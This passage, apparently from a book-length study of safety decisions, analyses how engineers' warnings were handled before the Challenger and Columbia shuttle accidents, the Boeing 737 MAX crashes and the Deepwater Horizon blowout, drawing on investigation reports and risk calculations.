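where p is the chance of erosion in the first ring of a given joint and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The curve gives about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. In past flights, gas had leaked past about 29% of the eroded rings. Multiplying 95% by 29% gives a 28% chance, for each joint, that the first ring would both erode and leak at 31°F.

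The panel next needed the chance that the backup ring would then fail too, but it could not estimate this from the flight records because no backup ring had ever failed. The 95% figure was also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. The panel offered the exercise only as an illustration of the method.

If the 13% and 2% estimates were even roughly right, waiting was clearly the better choice. It would have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points, so it was worth doing unless the delay was more than about a ninth as bad as losing a shuttle and its crew. But 2% is still twenty times the 0.1% line, which suggests that the shuttle should not have flown on a mild day either. According to Robison and colleagues, Thiokol's engineers also believed that NASA should stop flying until someone had found and fixed the cause of the leaks, but they had lost that argument in August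 1985 and felt unable to make it again. Instead they asked NASA not to launch below 53°F.

The 13% depends heavily on the shape of the curve. All the earlier flights had launched between 53°F and 81°F, so the curve has to extend 22 degrees below the coldest of them. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) argues that logistic regression is inherently unsuited to this. It prefers to combine the records with expert judgement, and its model gives different answers depending on how strong an effect of temperature the experts assume. The analysts of 1989 also already knew which variable to study. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they do not justify launching, because if the risk at 31°F could not be determined from the records, nobody had shown that it was low enough.

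#### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a critic of statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations*, he examined the 13 charts they prepared for the call. None related temperature to damage, and they gave joint temperatures for only two past flights. The engineers also emphasised soot, which invited the awkward comparison between the 53°F and 75°F flights because both had it. If they had plotted every flight, Tufte wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". The claim spread well beyond engineering. In *From Tog on Software Design*, Tog told software designers that Tufte's chart would have saved the astronauts.

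Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's chart. Boisjoly had asked in September 1985 for data that included air temperatures at past launches, but he had received none of it. Robison and colleagues also objected that Tufte scored all kinds of damage together, whereas the engineers specifically feared gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed in time. He also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, which could differ considerably. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air was at 64°F and the rings at about 53°F.

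Robison and colleagues also defend the soot comparison. On the 53°F flight, black grease covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on the 75°F flight the deposit was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. Together with the laboratory tests on cold rubber, this suggested that leaks got worse as the temperature fell. They admit that two flights make a weak argument, that four motors had fired successfully on test stands with their rings between 47°F and 50°F, and that the presentation could have been better.

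Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his side has the stronger argument about what the engineers could have shown that night. That argument also casts doubt on Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's remark that a graph of the seven damaged flights played an important part in the call. The engineers could hardly have plotted seven flights if they had ring temperatures for only two.

The two organisations deserve Tufte's criticism more than the engineers do. Thiokol and NASA had a year after the cold flight to collect the temperatures, and the Presidential Commission printed graphs of flights with and without damage within months of the accident. But a better chart probably would not have been enough. It would have shown that cold rings suffered more damage, and Mulloy already had an answer, since he expected the backup ring to seal.

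### The request for pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. Sally Ride, who served on both accident inquiries, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

By the same calculation as before, the 87 missions flown without a major incident between the two accidents rule out only loss rates above about 3.4%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. After a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers put off the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, whose author began studying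 the shuttle in 1988, reports that astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office had worried about the heat-shield tiles long before. But the board found no record of growing alarm about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left about the O-rings.

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers at several NASA centres began studying the foam strike without waiting for orders. It was larger than any they had seen, and they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center sent a request directly to the department. Shuttle managers cancelled it and apologised to the department for not going through "proper channels".

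The Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike, made its own request for pictures through NASA's engineering directorate. Managers asked the team to show a "mandatory need" for them but didn't explain how. The team had to show that the strike endangered the shuttle before it could get the pictures it needed to show this.

The board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, as they had before Challenger, by requiring engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Managers did not demand similar proof for their own belief that foam was harmless. NASA had never tested what foam from that part of the tank would do to the front edge of a wing. One expert who reassured managers knew about the shuttle's tiles but lacked the expertise to judge damage to the different material used on that edge.

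Cancelling Kennedy's request was close to an override, but filtering also played a part. The demoralised team left a slide about the need for better pictures out of its presentation. It described its damage analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but a manager then gave the Mission Management Team only a short spoken summary, which left out the uncertainty. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, was a programme manager well below the head of NASA. She said repeatedly that foam was not a threat to the flight. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, which a long investigation might have delayed.

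Columbia was already in orbit and had to come down eventually, so NASA did not face a go/no-go decision like Challenger's. The immediate question was whether to look at the wing, which would have taken few resources. Suppose taking pictures counts as a loss of 0.1 on the earlier scale, a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, and NASA would have had an even chance of saving the crew if it had found serious damage. The pictures would then have been worth taking if the chance of fatal damage was above 0.02%. Someone sure that nothing could be done for the crew would see no point in looking, but that belief also needed evidence.

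### If nobody can prove that a flight is safe

If managers had to wait for proof that a flight was completely safe, they would never launch anything, because absolute safety is as impossible to prove as certain failure. Anyone who objected could stop a launch, and managers would soon find ways around the rule. Boisjoly did not ask for such proof. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* he wrote that all space flight involves risk, and that people on the ground have the job of assessing and minimising it.

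The usual approach is to require evidence that the risk is below a stated level, rather than proof of safety. In a *safety case*, the people who want to proceed write down a claim, such as "under these conditions, the chance of losing the vehicle is below 1 in 1,000", and explain how their evidence supports it. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step. An objector only has to show a flaw in the argument, not prove that the vehicle will fail.

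A safety case for Challenger's joints at 31°F would have had to show that the first ring would seal in time or, if it didn't, that the backup would. The two rig tests at 30°F gave some support for the first ring, but the plate tests and the soot were evidence against it, and NASA's own classification didn't allow relying on the backup. Nobody could have supported a claim of 1 in 1,000 with that evidence, and those who wanted to launch would have had to find better evidence.

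Such a claim is useful only if its words have fixed meanings. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit found that NASA's new system for ranking hazards used labels such as "likely" and "unlikely". "Very unlikely" appeared to mean about one in a million in one column and sometimes one in a hundred in the next. With these labels, NASA could not rank a part that was likely to fail but unlikely to cause a disaster against a part with the opposite ratings. When the committee assigned illustrative numbers to the two, the first was twenty times as dangerous. The committee urged NASA to state its probabilities as numbers, with their uncertainty, and to write down the reasons for each.

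New equipment has rarely flown enough to show directly how likely it is to fail. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes a way to estimate that likelihood with less flight data. Engineers first model how a part might fail, use the physics to calculate a range of failure probabilities, and then adjust the range as tests and flights provide evidence.

A written safety case can still be unsound, so it needs a reader who is free to reject it. Thiokol's erosion limit was a written, numerical argument, but it did not hold for the nozzle joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that collecting everyone's signature at NASA's readiness reviews had in effect left no one accountable.

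An approval also needs to state the conditions it covers. NASA approved the field joint without setting a lower limit on seal temperature. If NASA had stated that the approval relied on flights with joints between 53°F and 81°F, the forecast of 26°F would have been enough to suspend it, and Mulloy would have had to make a new case for launching.

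## What happened to engineers' warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing's engineers raised doubts about the 737 MAX between 2012 and 2018, in emails, design meetings and test reports. Different colleagues and managers disposed of these doubts one at a time, and nobody heard all the warnings in one meeting and then chose to go ahead. The argument over Challenger's seals, by contrast, ended in one night, among people who knew they were deciding whether to launch.

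### Why the MAX had MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo airliner. The company put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The size and position of the engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed that the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, called the *angle of attack*, was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

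The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. A single faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight, and to do it again after the pilots had corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, and four times in about six minutes on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March.

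The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss the day before it crashed. A pilot riding in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the remedy, so the next crew did not know about it.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that under a contract from December 2011, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training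 was a "design objective".

Safety improvements that pilots would notice were harder to add because Boeing wanted the new aircraft to feel familiar, though that aim was not improper in itself. Rick Ludtke, a former Boeing engineer, told The Seattle Times that the programme's rule was to put nothing on the aircraft unless it was needed for the aircraft to function or win certification (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, *Boeing whistleblower*, 2019). Anyone who proposed an improvement therefore had to show that it was needed.

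The schedule mattered too. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, the vice president in charge of the MAX, called it an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its plans for retesting the aircraft's electronics. It later gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

### Synthetic airspeed

In February 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed adding *synthetic airspeed* to the MAX, a system the company's 787 already had. It calculates an aircraft's speed from its weight, angle of attack and control surface positions, and compares the result with the direct measurement. If the two disagree, the aircraft's automatic systems ignore the data.

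Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who studied past crashes to make new aircraft safer, later wrote in an internal ethics complaint that managers had twice rejected the system because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. He wrote that Teal, a vice president, heard the third request and rejected it for the same reasons. Another vice president, Todd Zarfos, had signed a memo recommending the system for the MAX.

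Teal's decision is the clearest case in the MAX's design of a senior manager considering engineers' proposal and rejecting it. It is a borderline case of overruling a safety objection, though, because the engineers were proposing a general improvement and nobody had yet identified MCAS as dangerous. Ewbank also filed his complaint seven weeks after the second crash, when the decision looked far more important than it had when Teal made it. But emails from 2013 confirm that engineers made the proposal and that managers were worried about cost and training.

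Ludtke thought there was "a very good chance" that the system would have prevented the crashes, while Ewbank wrote that nobody could be certain. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, told Gates and colleagues that he did not remember the system being ready to install, and that managers always dealt with anything the staff considered a safety issue. Boeing could also have got much the same protection more simply by making MCAS compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

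### The warnings about MCAS itself

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. One pilot's slow response doesn't show how most pilots would react, but Boeing could have repeated the test with others. Its engineers included the result in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing gave the result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and Boeing replied that it had no duty to share those documents with the FAA.

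On 17 December 2015, another Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Such a failure was less of a danger at the time because, according to Gates and colleagues, the original MCAS also needed a high g-force reading before it would act, and it could not push the nose down as far as the later version could.

That answer soon stopped being true. On 30 March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed, which Boeing needed to meet the FAA's requirements on stalling. From that month MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensor alone. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the sensor failed. As with the field joint on Challenger, people kept relying on an earlier judgement after the conditions it was based on had changed.

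Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. If that is true, this information was filtered out before it reached him. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them reported to him: "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." His answer helps explain the decision but does not fully excuse it, because a chief engineer who approves a system is responsible for asking how it can fail.

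Hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an engineer raised several concerns, including how faulty sensor readings would affect the system. His colleagues, mainly test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened on both fatal flights. The engineers' peers dismissed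 these two warnings, and seem to have believed that a competent pilot would cope. Nothing the committee quotes from the exchange mentions cost or training.

### Ed Pierson's appeal to stop the production line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. He wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane".

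Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson, a retired naval officer, testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production if it had such problems, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing went on increasing production. The quotation is Pierson's recollection, but his surviving email shows that he clearly warned someone with the power to act.

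Pierson's warning, however, was about the factory, not MCAS. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air aircraft came from an older 737, not from the Renton production line. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt it, and a mechanic in Indonesia fitted it the day before the crash. Pierson may have been right about the factory without having identified the cause of either crash.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

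The engineer who asked about single-sensor failure in 2015 and the one whose colleagues discounted his concerns after the 2016 test flight were both *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check on its behalf that designs meet its requirements. Although each warning had in theory already reached someone acting for the regulator, the FAA itself did not hear about the 2016 concerns, and at least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test without reporting it.

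In June 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the meeting's minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In August 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when their two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved design. The House committee acknowledged that the representatives did not break FAA rules every time they stayed silent.

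A whistleblower gave the committee the results of a survey Boeing conducted in 2016 among its representatives, whom the FAA relied on to report problems. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those who did not respond may have been more content or more afraid. The results also don't show how often pressure changed a decision, but the fear of reporting it is evidence of suppression.

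The FAA had few staff of its own to oversee the Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the agency's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 of them, or one for every 60.

### When FAA managers overruled their own experts

Reporting a problem to the FAA might not have been enough. The agency's managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, and the House committee describes one such dispute over protecting the 787 from lightning.

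The 787's lithium-ion battery is a more telling example because some of the batteries later caught fire. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee's Democratic staff that a colleague had warned FAA managers of a possible "catastrophic failure due to uncontrolled fire" unless the battery had a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the 787 without one. After the fires, it grounded the aircraft and let them fly again only with changes that included a steel box around the battery, vented to the outside. Collins said the engineer had proposed this in the first place.

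FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for ranking and displaying cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive on the MAX. Such systems had been common on newly designed airliners since 1982. The FAA openly made an exception to a rule, much as NASA did with its waivers, and the exception may have mattered in both crashes, when the pilots faced a confusing mixture of alarms.

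Managers may sometimes have good reason to overrule specialists, and investigators are more likely to collect the cases that went badly. But in a draft internal FAA survey from 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them.

### The months between the crashes

After Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, Boeing and the FAA could no longer treat a false activation of MCAS as a remote possibility. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their manuals for dealing with a stabilizer that moved by itself, but the order did not name MCAS. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on changing the software.

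An FAA analysis from early December estimated that, without a change to MCAS, a fleet expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The estimate may still have reassured officials that they had time. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the roughly 300 aircraft then in service would have had a little over a 1% chance of a crash in the next five months.

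For that estimate, the analysts assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a false activation. If only 90 out of 100 did, the chance of a crash within five months would rise to about 13%. Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly, because its own test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. The FAA had apparently never seen that result, so Boeing's failure to pass on the warning years earlier may have weakened the FAA's judgement at this critical point.

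There is less evidence about what Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, knew. He told a Senate hearing in October 2019 that he had learned before the second crash of messages in which Forkner discussed MCAS, but had seen the details only recently. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, accused him of misleading the public. It alleged that in November 2018 he approved a press release calling the MAX as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, after an internal Boeing review had found that MCAS posed a continuing safety issue. He paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the allegations.

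If the commission was right, Muilenburg knew about a hazard and the work to fix it. That would not show that he rejected an engineer's advice to ground the fleet or understood how likely another crash was.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Two days later, the FAA's acting head said that the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the MAX. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane without waiting for proof that the crashes had a common cause, and the FAA followed on 13 March. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chair, said that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with public safety" between the crashes. By then they had at least accepted a risk they knew about, but nobody has shown that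 the engineers who discussed MCAS in 2016 knowingly did so.

### Boeing's answers and the Forkner trial

Much of this history comes from the House committee's majority staff, who were arguing that both Boeing and the FAA were at fault. Both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee did not really dispute this, but answered that the regulations were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

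Other official reviews reached mixed conclusions. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, criticised Boeing for failing to simulate the many alarms the crews had faced. This supports the House committee's most important technical point, which concerned the assumption about how pilots would react. But a special committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Investigators also examined the two airlines' maintenance and the crews' performance, although Lion Air's captain and first officer each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s.

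The only allegation that prosecutors put to a jury was that Forkner had deceived the FAA. In messages to a colleague in November 2016, he described MCAS behaving wildly in a simulator and said that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for not correcting what he had told the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022.

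The verdict makes it harder to blame one technical pilot, though it does not show that the FAA knew what it needed to know. Boeing had partly done so in January 2021, when it admitted in a settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency. Neither Leverkuhn nor Teal, who had approved the redesign, faced charges.

### The case against Boeing, and its record since

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and met certain conditions for three years. On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel called a door plug came off a MAX in flight. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing later agreed to plead guilty.

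Boeing never pleaded guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and in 2025 the Justice Department negotiated an agreement that did not require a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

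O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026, and Curley reported in May that it would not reconsider (*5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). AVweb reported that payments from the new fund were about to begin (*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

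Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families supported the deal and that the company had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve. The charge concerned what Boeing told the FAA officials who assessed pilot training, so even a conviction would not have settled whether its managers were wrong to reject synthetic airspeed or to approve the redesign of MCAS. Civil claims continued, and in August 2026 *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* (Wood, 2026) reported that a third federal jury was about to consider damages for a death in the Ethiopian crash.

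Boeing's safety record since the crashes is mixed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations that included actions connected with the door plug and interference with the independence of safety officials. The interference suggests that the pressure found in the 2016 survey had not disappeared. Even so, in July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, as Walsh reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026).

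The FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights by Boeing's account (Boeing, 2026). According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026), the agency first required improvements, including an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor. A week after the certification, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was taking longer than expected to stabilise MAX production at 47 aircraft a month. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reported that Boeing had put off the next increase until the second half of 2027.

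The FAA paused its work on the MAX 10 in late September because of a software fault, then decided that the fault was not a safety concern and that Boeing did not have to fix it before certification. According to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing's MAX 10 After Long Wait*, some airlines had reportedly said they would not accept aircraft with that version of the software.

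## Who decided what on the Deepwater Horizon?

On the Deepwater Horizon, middle managers, engineers and rig supervisors made three much-criticised decisions within six days. BP was drilling a well called Macondo beneath a mile of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, Halliburton provided the cement, and only a few of the 126 people on board worked for BP. The explosion on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

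The most detailed account of the decisions is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed. The commission's investigators could not compel anyone to testify. The two BP supervisors in charge of the last test declined to speak to them, and the main Transocean men involved had died. Most of what is known about that test therefore comes from notes taken by BP's own investigators and from the recorded pressures.

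### How crews seal a deep well

Oil and gas deep underground can be under enough pressure to rise up any open hole. While drilling, a crew holds them back with *mud*, a dense fluid that fills the hole and presses down on them. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, but if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. The Macondo crew lost mud this way on 9 April. BP's engineers then drilled only a little further and decided to seal the well until the company was ready to produce oil from it.

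To seal a well, the crew lowers a steel pipe, called *casing*, and pumps cement down the inside. The cement flows out of the bottom and rises into the gap between the casing and the rock, where it hardens. Some stays inside the bottom of the casing as a plug. If the casing rests against one side of the hole, the cement can leave a channel of mud there, and gas may later rise through it. *Centralizers* are fitted around the casing to keep it near the middle of the hole.

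Nobody can see the finished cement, so crews check it indirectly. For a *cement evaluation log*, technicians lower an instrument that sends sound through the casing, which rings differently when there is solid cement behind it. In a *negative pressure test*, the crew replaces some of the mud with seawater so that the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure outside. If the pressure inside then climbs or fluid keeps flowing out, the seal has failed and oil or gas is leaking in.

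### Six centralizers or 21

On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer working in BP's Houston offices, modelled the cement job with new measurements of the hole. His model predicted channels in the cement with the six centralizers BP had on the rig, and much less channelling with 21. John Guide, the BP wells team leader who managed the rig's operations from Houston, was out of the office. Gregg Walz, who led the engineering team, got approval from Guide's superior, David Sims, to fly out 15 more centralizers.

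Guide reversed the decision the next day. The new centralizers needed separate collars to hold them in place, and he said the collars tended to come off, which could jam the casing on its way down. He also said installing them would take 10 hours. The collars were due by boat in time for the crew to use them, but Sims and Walz agreed to go back to six centralizers.

BP had created much of the centralizer shortage itself. Its January plan had called for at least 11, but in late March a junior engineer, Brian Morel, asked the supplier for seven to ten and settled for the six in stock. The supplier could still have made more of the preferred type in time.

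Nobody at BP told Gagliano about the reversal. He heard of it from a colleague on the rig and emailed BP to confirm, but got no answer. On the evening of 18 April he sent BP a report predicting "SEVERE" gas flow, but the crew had been lowering the casing since early morning. The next day he spoke to Walz about channelling, and Walz spoke to Guide, but BP kept to its plan.

This is the closest the case comes to an override, because Guide knew of Gagliano's objection and left it unresolved. But Guide was a middle manager with a technical reason of his own, and the head of engineering accepted his reason. Gagliano wasn't warning of a blowout either. He later told congressional investigators that he "did not think there would be a well control issue", and BP's engineers thought the worst result would be having to pump in more cement afterwards.

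Guide's decision is harder to defend because he could easily have checked it. His team could have asked the supplier's technician, who was on the rig, or BP's own cement specialist, or had Gagliano rerun the model with accurate figures, but it did none of these. BP's internal investigation later concluded that the team had mistakenly believed it received the wrong centralizers.

Whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout remains disputed. Halliburton said their absence caused the cement to fail, while BP said it probably made no difference. The National Oil Spill Commission's investigators accepted neither claim. Gagliano's last model used seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong reservoir pressure, and Halliburton had not produced a corrected version. The oil and gas probably came up through the plug inside the casing, which centralizers do not protect, but sound cement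 outside the casing would have kept them from reaching the plug.

Halliburton also had evidence of a problem with the cement itself. The company planned to make the cement lighter by filling it with nitrogen bubbles, which have to stay evenly spread while it sets. A test sample should have weighed 14.5 pounds per gallon throughout. In a test that ended around 15 April, the top weighed 15.7 and the bottom 15.1, a sign that the foam was unstable. Two days later Gagliano sent BP other laboratory results without mentioning this one. The investigators attributed the mistake to Halliburton's failure to review its tests properly. BP had received the results of an earlier failed test in March and still went ahead with the foam.

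### Sending the logging crew home

On 15 April, Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer, drew up a plan that required a cement evaluation log only if cement escaped into the rock during pumping. Technicians from Schlumberger, an oil services company, flew out to the rig in case the log was needed. On the morning of 20 April, the amount of fluid returning from the well suggested that no cement had escaped, so BP sent the technicians home. This saved about eight hours of rig time and the logging job's price of about $128,000.

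Hafle and his colleagues decided against a log themselves, without anyone overruling them, and nobody seems to have argued against the decision beforehand. A BP engineer who prepared wells for production asked Morel that day why there was no log, because he had thought the team was planning one. Gagliano was present when BP discussed its criteria, and later testified that he would have recommended a log but "was never asked".

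The returning fluid showed that cement had not leaked into the rock, but it did not show whether the cement contained mud or channels. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) says the team mistakenly believed that the cement job had succeeded. Under BP's internal rules, a team that did not plan to run a log should have placed 1,000 feet of cement above the highest oil or gas zone. The Macondo team planned about 500 feet, the legal minimum, because a taller column might have cracked the rock.

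Most companies would not have run a log at this stage. The cement can take more than 48 hours to harden fully, so getting a reliable log might have taken longer than the eight hours BP saved. The National Oil Spill Commission's investigators still thought BP should have run one, because the cement job was unusually risky and the crew would soon depend on it alone. But they could not say that a log would have prevented the blowout. The log might have found channels outside the casing, but it could not have examined the plug inside.

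### The failed pressure test

Only the negative pressure test could check the cement at the bottom, yet Morel left it out of his first plan for closing the well. Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig (*well site leaders*), also left it out when he briefed the crew. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's senior manager on board, told him to add it, and the crew ran the test on the afternoon of 20 April.

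The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe and closed it three times, and each time the pressure rose again. The third time it reached 1,400 pounds per square inch, about what they would have seen with no cement in the well. A leaking rubber seal could have explained the first rise, but the crew had tightened the seal before the other two.

Kaluza discussed the reading with the Transocean crew and Don Vidrine, who was about to take over from him. According to the BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, said heavy fluid was pressing down on the closed seal and raising the pressure beneath it. He called this a "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said no such effect existed. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed it.

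Vidrine insisted on a second test using another pipe, the *kill line*. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two readings should have matched, since both pipes led into the same well. The kill line may have been clogged by a thick fluid that BP had pumped in earlier. BP had made the fluid from leftover materials to avoid disposing of them as hazardous waste, and nobody had tested it for this purpose. At about 8 p.m. the group accepted the kill-line result. The crew began removing more mud, and the well blew out within two hours.

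All the companies now agree that the test showed the cement had failed. An interim report by the National Academies said the decision to proceed despite these repeated warnings had triggered the accident. Repairing the cement would have kept the rig at Macondo longer, but the men's own lives depended on reading the test correctly. Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect in an email several days after the explosion, which suggests he believed it.

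Industry practice gave the final decision to the well site leaders, Kaluza and Vidrine, but the investigators concluded that the group decided together. If the BP witnesses are right, the two men deferred to a contractor's crew because it seemed more experienced. Transocean disputes that account, and Anderson died before he could give his own.

Several executives were touring the rig that day. One from Transocean noticed that the crew was confused and asked Harrell and another senior man to stay and help. Sims and Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, were also on board, but the well site leaders consulted neither. When O'Bryan later read Kaluza's explanation of the bladder effect, he replied with several lines of question marks. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine told Hafle by phone that the crew had resolved problems with the test. NASA officials had received a similar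 reassurance about Thiokol's objection.

### Why nobody stopped the job

The rig crew had authority to stop work if they saw a safety problem, but this was of little use because they didn't recognise one. Neither BP nor Transocean had trained its staff to interpret a negative pressure test, and BP's instructions did not say what pressures to expect or what counted as a failure. A trainee BP well site leader questioned the bladder effect, then accepted Anderson's answer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the crew had done what made sense to them at the time, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

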